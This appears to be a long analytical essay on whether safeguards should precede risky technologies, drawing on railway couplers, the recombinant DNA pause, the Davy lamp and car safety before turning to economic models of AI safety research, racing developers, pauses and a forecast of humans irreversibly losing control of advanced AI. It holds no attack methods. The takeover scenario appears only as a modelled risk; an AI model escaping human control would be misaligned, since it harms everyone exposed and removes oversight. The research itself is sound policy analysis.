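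George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869 that let the engineer brake every car from the locomotive, and by 1872 he had one that stopped the train automatically if the air line broke. In 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler that locked by itself when two cars met. Passenger trains soon used air brakes, but most freight trains went without them for another twenty years.

The delay came more from the way freight traffic worked than from the inventions. Cars traveled over many companies' tracks and shared trains with other companies' cars. An automatic coupler works properly only with a compatible one, and an air brake works only if the air line runs unbroken from the locomotive. A railway that refitted its own cars would see little benefit until the others did the same. It also paid little for workers' injuries while it waited, because courts generally held that a worker who took a dangerous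 job had accepted the danger.

The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 dealt with both obstacles. It required automatic couplers on all cars in interstate traffic and enough power brakes on each train for the engineer to control its speed. Under the Act, workers hurt by equipment that violated these rules were not considered to have accepted the risk, so they could sue. The railways had until 1898 to comply, and the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, later extended the deadline to August 1900.

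Coupling accidents dropped from nearly 11,000 in 1892 to just over 2,000 in 1902. The workforce grew by more than 40% in the same decade, so the risk per worker fell by over 85%. A drop that large, in exactly the type of accident the coupler should prevent, is hard to explain without the coupler.

Brakes and couplers solved a specific problem very well, but the effect on total deaths was much smaller. About 2,700 railway workers died on the job in 1893 (3.1 per thousand employees), 3,000 in 1902 (2.5 per thousand) and 4,500 in 1907 (2.7 per thousand). Heavier traffic and the many dangers that the law did not address offset part of the gain, and railway work remained dangerous.

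The case is also an imperfect example of good order, because American railways had been running for more than sixty years when Congress acted. The law therefore required the refit of a huge amount of equipment already in use. During the refit, trains had both old and new couplers, and a brakeman still had to step between the cars when the two kinds met. The law shortened the time that brakemen would remain exposed to this danger and made all the railways change together.

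An earlier law could have done the same. The ICC counted about 7,000 coupling accidents in 1889, and the number kept rising until the refit was well under way. If the requirement had taken full effect in 1890 instead of 1900, and had prevented four-fifths of 7,000 accidents a year, more than 50,000 workers would have escaped injury or death. Both devices were almost twenty years old by 1890, so the law would not have had to wait for a new invention. But the railways' own engineers settled on Janney's type of coupler only in 1887, and a law passed much sooner might have imposed a worse design.

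### The pause on recombinant DNA

Of the four cases, only genetic engineering had its safeguard near the beginning. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed they could splice a gene from another organism into a bacterium, which then copied it as it multiplied. The combined DNA is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed a similar experiment after colleagues objected. It would have put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

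In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiments. The first would give bacteria an ability they did not naturally have, either to make toxins or to resist antibiotics. The second would insert DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, university researchers complied.

About 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Some precautions were physical, from ordinary good practice up to sealed rooms. The more original precaution was to put the new genes into weakened bacteria that would die if they escaped the laboratory. Roy Curtiss and colleagues at the University of Alabama built a strain of *E. coli* that needed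 nutrients missing from the human gut. This took more than a year, much longer than people at the meeting had expected. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American research, issued guidelines in June 1976 and approved the strain later that year.

The delay was modest. The pause lasted seven months and covered only certain experiments, although some researchers then had to wait for the guidelines, the weakened bacteria or a suitable room. The race to make human insulin is one example. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work to a British military laboratory because it could not find a secure enough room at home. Its rivals at the company Genentech and the City of Hope medical center built the insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not restrict, and had bacteria producing human insulin that same year. American regulators approved it as a medicine in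 1982. It's hard to see how the rules could have delayed this by more than a year or two, and in the meantime people with diabetes could use insulin from pigs and cattle. Nobody has a good estimate of the delay across the whole field.

The harm the scientists feared has not appeared, and half a century of recombinant DNA research has caused no known outbreak. In the late 1970s researchers found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was a poor colonizer of the gut, and that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

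The absence of accidents under strict rules would prove little, because the rules might have prevented them. The years after the rules were relaxed are more informative. If ordinary gene-splicing had been seriously dangerous without containment, the danger should have become apparent once millions of experiments were done that way. The original worry was not entirely mistaken, however. NIH still requires special approval for some of the work named in the 1974 letter, such as giving bacteria the genes for the most lethal toxins.

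Some of the people involved later regretted the pause, including James Watson, who had signed the letter. Given what was known by 1980, the pause looks largely unnecessary. But the people deciding in 1974 had a new technique that could plausibly create a new disease, and they had no measurements of the risk. A short delay would let them get those measurements, so pausing seems like a good decision even though the danger turned out to be small.

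The pause was also unusually easy to arrange. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world could do the experiments, most depended on a handful of public funders, and no company yet had a product to protect. The pause did not restrain anyone who wanted a dangerous microbe. During the same years the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons program, which later used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

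### What four cases can show

The delays look different when divided into the time before a usable safeguard existed and the time before most people used it.

| | Technology in wide use | Usable safeguard exists | Safeguard in wide use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery | Late 1840s | 1847 (hand washing) or 1867 (Lister) | 1880s |
| Cars | 1920s | About 1950 | Early 1990s |
| Railways | 1850s | 1869–1873 | 1900 |
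| Recombinant DNA | Late 1970s | 1976 | 1976 |

The dates are approximate, and "wide use" is a matter of judgment in every row. But in each of the three late cases, adopting the safeguard took about as long as inventing it, or longer, so faster research would have closed only part of the gap. The rest depended on laws, common standards and habits, and on whether the people who had to change their behavior could see how they would benefit.

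Some of the early delay may have been unavoidable. Sandberg points out that some technologies cannot arrive before the ones they depend on, as the telescope could not precede clear glass. People can sometimes see such a dependency in advance. In 1714 Emanuel Swedenborg noted that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor powerful enough for its weight. Lister's method similarly had to wait for Pasteur's work, but everything needed to make a lap belt already existed in 1925.

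The same test is useful for AI, where some safeguards can't be developed without the dangerous technology itself. Curtiss could build a weakened bacterium with existing methods while the risky experiments waited. Researchers can similarly design secure chips before the models that will run on them exist, but they can't study the inner workings of a model that nobody has trained. For safeguards that depend on studying a model, a pause helps most after the first models of a new type are trained and before they are widely released.

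Hindsight also distorts these cases by making the right safeguard look obvious. In the 1870s, a hospital that wanted to prevent infection had to choose between rival methods. Lister used carbolic acid, while the surgeon Lawson Tait relied on strict cleanliness. Tait reported only 3 deaths in 100 operations to remove ovarian cysts, all done without Lister's procedures. Modern surgery combines ideas from both men. Lister's followers later told the story as a rescue from ignorance. Brown gives the example of Alexander Ogston, who recalled surgeons operating in filthy coats before antisepsis. That memory seems to have been shaped partly by a later concern with sterile clothing, which Lister and many of his followers had at first doubted or opposed.

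The selection of cases is a more serious limitation. These four are famous largely because the harm was great or the decision dramatic. Books about safety rarely cover technologies whose safeguards came late without much consequence, or those that people abandoned because no safeguard ever came. A different four, such as the miners' lamp, email, the locks on nuclear weapons and the treaties against nuclear tests, would lead to different lessons about how safeguards fail or spread. Four chosen cases can show that a bad order sometimes does harm and that people can sometimes change the order, but not how often either happens. To learn that, someone would have to list the important technologies of a period before looking at how they turned out, and then date the arrival of each one and its safeguards.

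These four cases also provide little evidence about the worst outcomes people fear from AI, because none shows what happens when a safeguard comes late for a harm that is both real and impossible to reverse. Surgery, cars and railways harmed people one or a few at a time, so society could count the victims, learn from them and adopt safeguards decades late. With recombinant DNA, people feared an epidemic that might have spread before anyone understood it, but the danger proved small.

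## When a protective technology increases the danger

A safeguard can arrive before the danger, work as its designers intended, and still leave people worse off. People may take more risks because it protects them. A company may release a dangerous product that it would have held back without the safeguard. Some safeguards also protect their owners so well that the owners can attack others more safely.

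### The Davy lamp and gassier mines

Coal seams give off methane, and in the early 1800s a miner's candle could make it explode. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy designed an oil lamp with fine wire gauze around the flame. The gauze let gas in but kept the flame from getting out. The lamp cost only five or six shillings, and a colliery near Newcastle tried it in January 1816.

Recorded deaths rose by 20% after safety lamps were introduced, from 447 in the 18 years before to 538 in the 18 years after, according to a House of Commons committee report of 1835. Boyd's history *Coal Mines Inspection* says the committee attributed the rise to higher coal production, larger workings, and owners opening seams with more gas in them. In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* (1829), the mining engineer John Buddle had already told the House of Lords that the lamp had reduced explosions,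 but that about as many people died as before because owners were now working mines they "could not have possibly worked without it". Some old collieries had also reopened.

The committee admitted that it had failed to get accurate figures, and many counties sent none, so better reporting alone could account for the 91 extra deaths. According to the Pitt Rivers Museum, explosions had also become more common before the lamp existed, as mines went deeper. Coal output very probably grew by more than a fifth between the two periods, in which case fewer people died per ton.

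Gassier seams were only part of the problem. A single broken wire or a strong draft made the lamp unsafe, and it gave so little light that many miners kept using candles. A later committee found in 1852 that owners had neglected ventilation because they relied too much on the lamp. Buddle worked for the owners, and it suited them that he blamed the seams rather than the way they ran the mines.

Total harm equals the amount of risky activity multiplied by the harm per unit. If a safeguard removes a fraction *r* of the harm per unit, total harm rises only if activity grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *r*). Activity must more than double to outweigh a safeguard that halves the harm per unit, and grow more than tenfold to outweigh one that removes 90% of it. Large improvements are therefore hard to offset. In France, the number of coal miners grew by about two-thirds between 1885 and the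 turn of the century, yet deaths from methane explosions fell by three-quarters.

Extra activity also has benefits, as it did when anesthesia made more patients willing to have surgery. The safety lamp led to more coal and more work. But miners bore the risk and often had to buy their own lamps, while the profits went to the mine owners.

### Safer cars and riskier drivers

Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. In the best-known claim about it, Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely canceled the benefit of new car safety rules by driving more dangerously. He estimated that fewer people were dying inside cars but more pedestrians were being killed.

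Later research does not support such a large effect in ordinary driving. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell reports that many studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no compensation. The evidence for a large effect is strongest in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where driving slightly faster can win a race, while an ordinary driver gains little from the same risk.

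The long record of American road deaths also makes full compensation hard to believe. To cancel the 56% drop in occupants' fatality risk between the late 1950s and 2012, drivers would have had to crash about 2.3 times as often per mile, in crashes just as severe. Partial compensation is still likely. Trammell repeats the well-known argument that people would surely slow down if every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. He adds that drivers take years to notice that their cars have become safer, so studies may miss the opposite response.

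### Safety that makes a risky product usable

Competition gives AI companies more reason than most drivers to turn extra safety into extra speed. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) examines whether safety breakthroughs always make AI safer. In its model, each developer chooses a balance between safety and performance. A breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but developers can respond by building a more capable and riskier system.

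Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that developers can use up the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough by converting it into performance. The exception is a developer already at the "performance boundary", where any further performance would cost too much. That developer can't convert the breakthrough into performance, so the risk falls. Oddly, this means a small safety improvement helps most when developers are reckless and already at that boundary.

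The improvement can raise total risk only if it ends some restraint. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states racing to deploy a military technology. In each round a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version offers a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Otherwise, the winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −*e*, where *e* is between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between the states.

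Suppose the two states are level and *e* is 0.3. The other settings come from the draft's charts. The weaker version causes a disaster in 5% of attempts and fails harmlessly in half of them, while the powerful version fails harmlessly in only 5%. After each round, each state has a 25% chance of learning how to make the technology safe.

With these numbers, both states are willing to stick to the weaker version as long as the powerful one has more than about a 21% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that the race ends in disaster is then about 9%. Now suppose safety research cuts the powerful version's risk from 22% to 20%. Both states then gain by switching to it, so they do, and the chance that the race ends in disaster jumps to about 21%. More research lowers that chance, but it doesn't fall back below 9% until the powerful version's risk is about 8%.

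So better safety raises total risk when it leads rivals to start using the powerful version of AI but doesn't make that version safe enough to offset the added danger. More enmity never lowers the risk in this model, but it does make safety research more likely to help, because bitter rivals are probably using the powerful version already.

How seriously to take this result is debatable. Modeling Cooperation calls a net rise in risk "highly unlikely" in practice, because in the model behind its app, risk rises overall only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins. The sudden jump in the example also depends on the states having only two versions to choose from. With many versions, they would move toward riskier ones more gradually.

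However, Trammell shows that total risk can rise even with a smooth choice and only one developer. Let *S* be the amount of safety work that others have done and *C* the capability the developer chooses. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant, 2.718. The developer values survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. It therefore maximizes

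*e*^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

The best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is less than *k*. In the table, *k* is 1, and a second case assumes that capability above 3 is of no further use to the developer.

| Safety work *S* | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
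| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Safety work always lowers the chance of survival unless there is a limit, in which case it first does harm and then helps. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first ones, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be few crashes. Early safety work led to more crashes by making flying popular, but later work made each flight much safer, since an airline gains little by flying recklessly.

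The developer always benefits by its own reckoning. With no limit, its expected benefit rises from 1 to about 4 as *S* goes from 1 to 10. But everyone else also faces the risk of catastrophe and may gain much less from the extra capability.

These models apply only if safety concerns are holding developers back. A commenter on Trammell's post doubted that they were, in which case safety work would simply help. Trammell mostly agreed about the AI systems of the time but thought there was a good chance this would change. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* adds that developers don't always choose safety measures by weighing the safety gained against what they give up for it, although models of this kind assume they do.

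In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Stafford and colleagues had predicted this for rivals who are behind but can still win, provided enmity is high. The experiment doesn't show that a safer technology leads to more disasters, and the support for that claim is still theoretical. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high.

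Helping a careful developer can backfire in a similar way. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because that developer can win easily and spend heavily on safety. But subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes everyone less safe.

### Did human feedback speed up AI?

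The main real-world example in this debate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop RLHF to make models do what people want. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off a surge of investment in AI.

Trammell separates two arguments that critics make. One is risk compensation, meaning that more reliable models made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. The other is that RLHF made the models more useful, which brought in money and sped up the development of further capabilities. This second effect could occur even if no company ever thought about safety.

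Paul Christiano, one of the main developers of RLHF, defended the work in 2023. He argued that it had little effect on the pace of AI, since training models to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and that companies would have adopted RLHF soon anyway.

The timing partly fits the critics' account. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, since 2020 without a similar public response. But ChatGPT also had a better underlying model and a simple chat window, and it was free, so we can't tell from its success how much RLHF contributed. RLHF probably brought wide use forward, perhaps by months, but there is no good estimate. Whether that did harm also depends on what people learned from using the models earlier.

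### Safeguards that are also weapons

A safeguard that protects only one side can also increase the danger, because it can threaten the other side. Nielsen's example is the shield against long-range missiles that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s, which many analysts thought would make nuclear war more likely.

Suppose, for example, that a country's missile shield can stop 100 warheads and its enemy has 1,000. If the enemy attacks first, 900 get through, so the shield is nearly useless. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 900 of the enemy's warheads, the shield can stop the remaining 100. The enemy can see this, and in a crisis it may decide to fire before it loses its missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such shields, largely for this reason.

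Forces that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back are just as hard to classify. They exist to destroy another country, but they may prevent a war by making a first strike pointless. Nielsen thinks their classification can depend on a government's military doctrine, its relations with the other country and how easily it could use the same forces to strike first.

Even vaccines can help an attacker. An army could vaccinate its own side and then release the disease, or a government could deny the vaccine to a group it wants to harm. Nielsen still counts vaccines as protective overall, and sharing them widely removes most of this danger. Sharing helps less with AI models that find software flaws, since attackers can use those models as well as defenders, or with identity systems, since a government could use them to watch people.

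More broadly, Nielsen doubts whether any technology can be called "protective". Some informed people have told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive because they might help humans keep up with AI. Others have told him they are obviously offensive because a company or government might use them to control people. Similarly, some people want geoengineering as a defense against climate change, while others fear it could disrupt the Indian monsoon.

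This is a good objection to permanent lists of protective technologies. It is weaker against a specific claim, such as the claim that a particular vaccine would reduce deaths from a particular virus if it were available to everyone. Nielsen accepts that fire-resistant building materials and improvements in aircraft safety clearly reduce risk. He is much less sure about the long-run effects of new technologies, and those are the cases where putting safeguards first is supposed to help.

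### Judging a safeguard in advance

People have often misjudged technologies. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used his work to build stealth aircraft.

Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell before anybody built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more destructive than a chemical one. Prediction is also easier, in his view, when a technology improves gradually and spreads slowly, as cars did, and when the safeguard acts directly on the problem and people can measure the result without arguing about values. He expects prediction to work less well for general-purpose technologies,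 whose effects are many and indirect.

The Davy lamp meets most of these conditions, which suggests that they are not enough. It acted directly on the cause of explosions, and anyone could count the deaths. The conditions leave out how people respond to a safeguard. Mine owners' response was partly predictable, because they already knew of valuable seams that were too gassy to work by candlelight.

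Nielsen's remedy is to keep reassessing each technology, using independent evaluators with different backgrounds. Sandberg also wants several evaluators, but mainly because a good safeguard needs only one backer, as in the earlier example of the fifty funders.

The lamp's history shows why a review should be independent, and that it can also fail for other reasons. The 1835 committee tested every known safety lamp in a London laboratory, and gas exploded inside all but one design. But the committee relied on Buddle for the cost of digging extra ventilation shafts, and a committee in South Shields later argued that he had greatly exaggerated that cost. The 1835 report recommended no law and, according to *Coal Mines Inspection*, hardly anyone read it. Parliament did not introduce regular underground safety inspections until 1850.

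### A test for any proposed safeguard

These questions apply to a mine lamp as well as to a new method for controlling AI.

1. What does the danger currently stop people from doing? Estimate how much more of it they would do with the safeguard, and compare that with the break-even factor, 1/(1 − *r*). If the harm falls on people who don't share the benefits, even breaking even may be a bad deal.
2. Does it mainly make safer what people already use, or what they are holding back? Trammell recommends looking for safety work of the first sort, other things being equal. If a safeguard would unlock something much more dangerous, it may need to come with a limit on capability or use.
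3. What could a hostile government or company do if it alone had the safeguard? If the answer is alarming, ask whether giving it to everyone would remove the advantage.
4. Who will measure the total harm after people start using it, and what can they do if it rises? They should not depend on the developer for their information, and they should check again whenever the technology or its users change.

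When a safeguard increases the danger, it is often better to supplement it, and only sometimes better to abandon it. Mine owners, for example, could have used the Davy lamp and also dug better ventilation shafts.

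## Models of how much safety work must come first

How much safety work should come before a more capable AI depends partly on how dangerous it is to wait. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* separates two kinds of risk. State risk builds up with the time spent in a vulnerable state, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit. Step risk comes from making a transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence, however long it takes. Delay adds state risk, and it lowers step risk only if people use the time to make the transition safer.

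*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that postponing superintelligence by a year is worthwhile if the extra safety research lowers the risk from AI by more than other risks grow during that year. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent), and that each year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters add about one chance in a million per year. If these were the only other risks, a year of delay would prevent about 10,000 times as much risk as it adds. The case against delay therefore has to rest on other harms, such as wars, engineered diseases, or the deaths of people waiting for better medicine.

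### Whether superintelligence should come first

In 2002, Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence before molecular nanotechnology by comparing two step risks. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, so he asked which technology would help more with the dangers of the other. He expected superintelligence to help with defenses against nanomachines, but nanotechnology to do little to make superintelligence safe.

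Suppose, to use invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 10%, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1%. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.99, or about 21%. If nanotechnology comes first and does not reduce the risk from superintelligence, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.

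Nielsen replies that superintelligence might help offense more than defense. If it doubled the risk from nanotechnology to 20%, developing superintelligence first would raise the total risk to 36%. Making the AI obedient wouldn't rule this out, because an attacker could have one too.

The argument also leaves out the extra years that AI safety researchers would have if nanotechnology came first. In the example, cutting the risk from superintelligence from 20% to below 12% in that time would make this the safer order, even if superintelligence would have helped defenders as much as Bostrom hoped. So the case for "AI first" depends on whom the AI would help and on how quickly safety research makes it less dangerous. Nielsen still finds it at least plausible, though unsettling, that using superintelligence to develop protective technologies will turn out to be essential.

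### Speeding everything up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the idea of state risk to technology as a whole. In their simplest model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the current level of technology. At a level with a 1% yearly risk, the chance of catastrophe is about 18% over twenty years and about 10% over ten. If no safe level lies ahead, a catastrophe eventually happens however fast technology advances. Stopping for good also makes one certain unless the present level is perfectly safe. They give the example of a world that keeps reliving the century after 1924, with its nuclear standoffs, until one replay presumably ends in disaster.

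Some models predict that the world will eventually become safer, mainly because people spend more on safety as they get richer, when extra purchases matter less to them and staying alive matters more. Risk could therefore rise as dangerous technologies arrive and fall later. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) lists signs that rich countries have been shifting toward safety for decades, including health's growing share of research spending.

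Rivalry between countries could prevent this. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. The wealth effect is then much weaker, because a country that gives up a weapon may lose safety as well as income.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that faster technological growth can lower the odds of survival if safeguards don't speed up with it. In their counterexample, the yearly hazard is the technology level, (1 + *t*)^*k*, multiplied by a safeguard factor, (1 + *t*)^(−2), where *t* is time in years. A higher *k* means faster technological growth, but the safeguard factor falls on the same schedule whatever *k* is. Civilization's chance of surviving forever is 37% if *k* is 0, 14% if *k* is 0.5, and zero if *k* is 1 or more. Their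 optimism about growth therefore depends on safeguards keeping pace, which is doubtful for safeguards that need new laws.

If each risky experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens, doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total step risk. But experiments may be more dangerous when people rush them. According to a passage from a newer version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate may be limited in that case, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The Trammell and Aschenbrenner abstract of December 2025 adds that this rate "may easily be high".

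Clancy asks the same question about biology, where faster science brings better medicine but may also let more people engineer deadly viruses. If extinction is impossible, the benefits outweigh the harm unless these viruses kill more than about 0.15% of people per year, and forecasters expect far fewer deaths. If extinction is possible, the answer depends on whose forecasts to believe and how much the long-run future is worth. In a large forecasting tournament, specialists' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-term questions. Using the specialists' numbers, faster science does more harm than good in one version of the model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare.

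Clancy also considers an argument for getting through the dangerous period quickly. Science might eventually strengthen defense relative to offense, for example by making it easier to stop an outbreak than to start one, and faster science would reach that point sooner. But the argument fails in a scenario Clancy describes, where the defenses come from AI and funding for academic biology doesn't affect when they arrive. Faster biology would then bring the weapons sooner but not the defenses. As with growth in general, the disagreement is about whether the safeguards speed up too.

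The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could speed up only the useful technologies. He thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related, and that attempts to keep them apart would fail within about a decade. Clancy replies that keeping them apart for several years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

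The models so far treat technology as a whole, but Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how much safety research a single AI laboratory must do before its systems become too dangerous. The regulator in this model promises a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in any month. It also promises a deadline, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival doesn't overtake.

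The model covers the period between an AI that can do all of software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judges that going through this period at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of humans irreversibly losing control.

The danger at any moment is

*λ* = [*h(F)* + *k(F)* × *dF/dt*] × *e*^(−*S*)

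Here *λ* is the hazard rate per month, and *F* is capability, from 0 to 1. The first term, *h(F)*, is the state hazard of operating a model that capable. The second, the step hazard, is the danger of each gain in capability, *k(F)*, multiplied by the speed of the gains, *dF/dt*. *S* is safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both kinds of hazard.

Hazard adds up over time, and a total hazard of *H* gives a risk of 1 − *e*^(−*H*). The 75% risk corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39, three-quarters of which falls in the last three months.

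Slowing down doesn't reduce total step hazard, because the lab still makes the same gains. It does add state hazard, because the lab operates each model for longer. If safety research achieves nothing and a regulator limits capability research so that development takes 30 months instead of 18, the risk rises by 5.4 percentage points, to about 80%. In this model, the extra time helps mainly by allowing more safety research.

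Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Safety research must therefore cut the hazard by a factor of 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings. If the lab used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months at the model's standard productivity, so the minimum is about 17 months of research.

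The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus another 12. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the model assumes. The true minimum is higher, because a lab that spent all its compute on safety would never develop the final AI model.

### Why a year of safety research can cost less than it seems

Gan proposes that the lab do only safety research for a year and then "replay" the development it would have done at full speed. The replay would still leave room for more safety work, because the lab's compute doubles every six months and will have quadrupled by the time development resumes.

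The table sets the lab's initial compute at 100 units. At full speed, half of it goes to capability research.

| Months since development began | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research needed | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Total compute, starting at once | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Total compute, starting a year late | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

The late lab follows the same path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, so it can give the other seven-eighths to safety research. In the model, returns diminish so quickly that raising safety's share of compute from the usual 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, while raising it to 87.5% makes learning 2.6 times as fast. The lab can therefore learn almost as fast during development as it did during the year of waiting.

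Under this plan, the lab can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The minimum for any plan is 57%. Most of the difference comes from step hazard, which equals state hazard at the end of development. Including it doubles the total hazard, so the lab must halve the hazard about 6.8 times instead of 5.8.

With productivity at that 69% bound, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a 75% risk at full speed. The comparison somewhat understates the plan's benefit because the 75% figure assumes standard productivity, at which the plan's risk would be 2%.

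Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. They would get no service for the first 30 months, so they would lose all the value from the first two years. The five-year loss is much smaller because growing compute and better models make later services worth far more. At full speed, the first two years provide only about 7% of the five-year value. A real company would still need someone to pay for its chips during the 30 months without customers.

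If the regulator can be confident that productivity is at least at its standard level, a plan that gives up less value works. The lab spends 7.5 months on safety research alone, then splits its compute between capability (21%), safety (40%) and customers (39%). This plan gives up 4.1% of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value, and it leaves an 8% risk.

### How far to trust the numbers

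Gan calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The productivity figure comes from another AI Futures Project judgment, that requiring companies to prove their models are safe enough would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan represents this policy as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive research would have to be to achieve that reduction. The model can show what follows from these judgments, but it can't provide evidence for them.

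The answer changes considerably with the inputs. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the ceiling and everything else stayed the same, the final model would need only about 2.1 halvings, or six months of safety research. Gan instead lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk, which leaves the required productivity unchanged. If development at full speed took 36 months, doing the safety research first would mean giving up 43% of five-year services instead of 13%.

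The plan also depends on lessons from early models still applying to later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, the plan would work only if safety research were about 7% more productive than the standard value.

A monthly ceiling on hazard also limits total risk only loosely. A lab that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe. The plan's total risk is much lower because its hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end.

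The model assumes that the lab obeys, that outside assessors can measure its hazard, and that inspectors can tell safety research from capability research. Telling them apart is difficult when the same experiment can serve both. The model represents the rival only as a fixed 12-month limit, though companion papers extend it to races and to agreements between countries.

The most robust result, which doesn't depend on the particular numbers, is that no regulator can guarantee both a tight ceiling on risk and a deadline if safety research might be arbitrarily unproductive. Evidence about how much current safety methods reduce risk, and whether they still work on stronger models, would therefore help show how much delay is needed.

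### Pausing early or late

In the standard version of Gan's model, the best time to pause is at the start. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) recommends nearly the reverse. Under his policy of "swift to harbor, slow to berth", developers would move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

His reason is that researchers learn most when they can study the actual system. They can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, followed by about a year of fast progress and then much slower gains. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is even worth speeding up earlier development to reach the productive period sooner.

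Gan's model gives this some support if early knowledge fades and later research is more productive. If only half the knowledge carries over to the final AI model and safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best start for a 12-month pause moves to about month 9. Starting then cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for starting at once. With only one of these changes, starting at or near the beginning is still best. Under the standard assumptions, an extra month of ordinary safety research after about month 16 raises total risk, because the AI model already in use is too dangerous.

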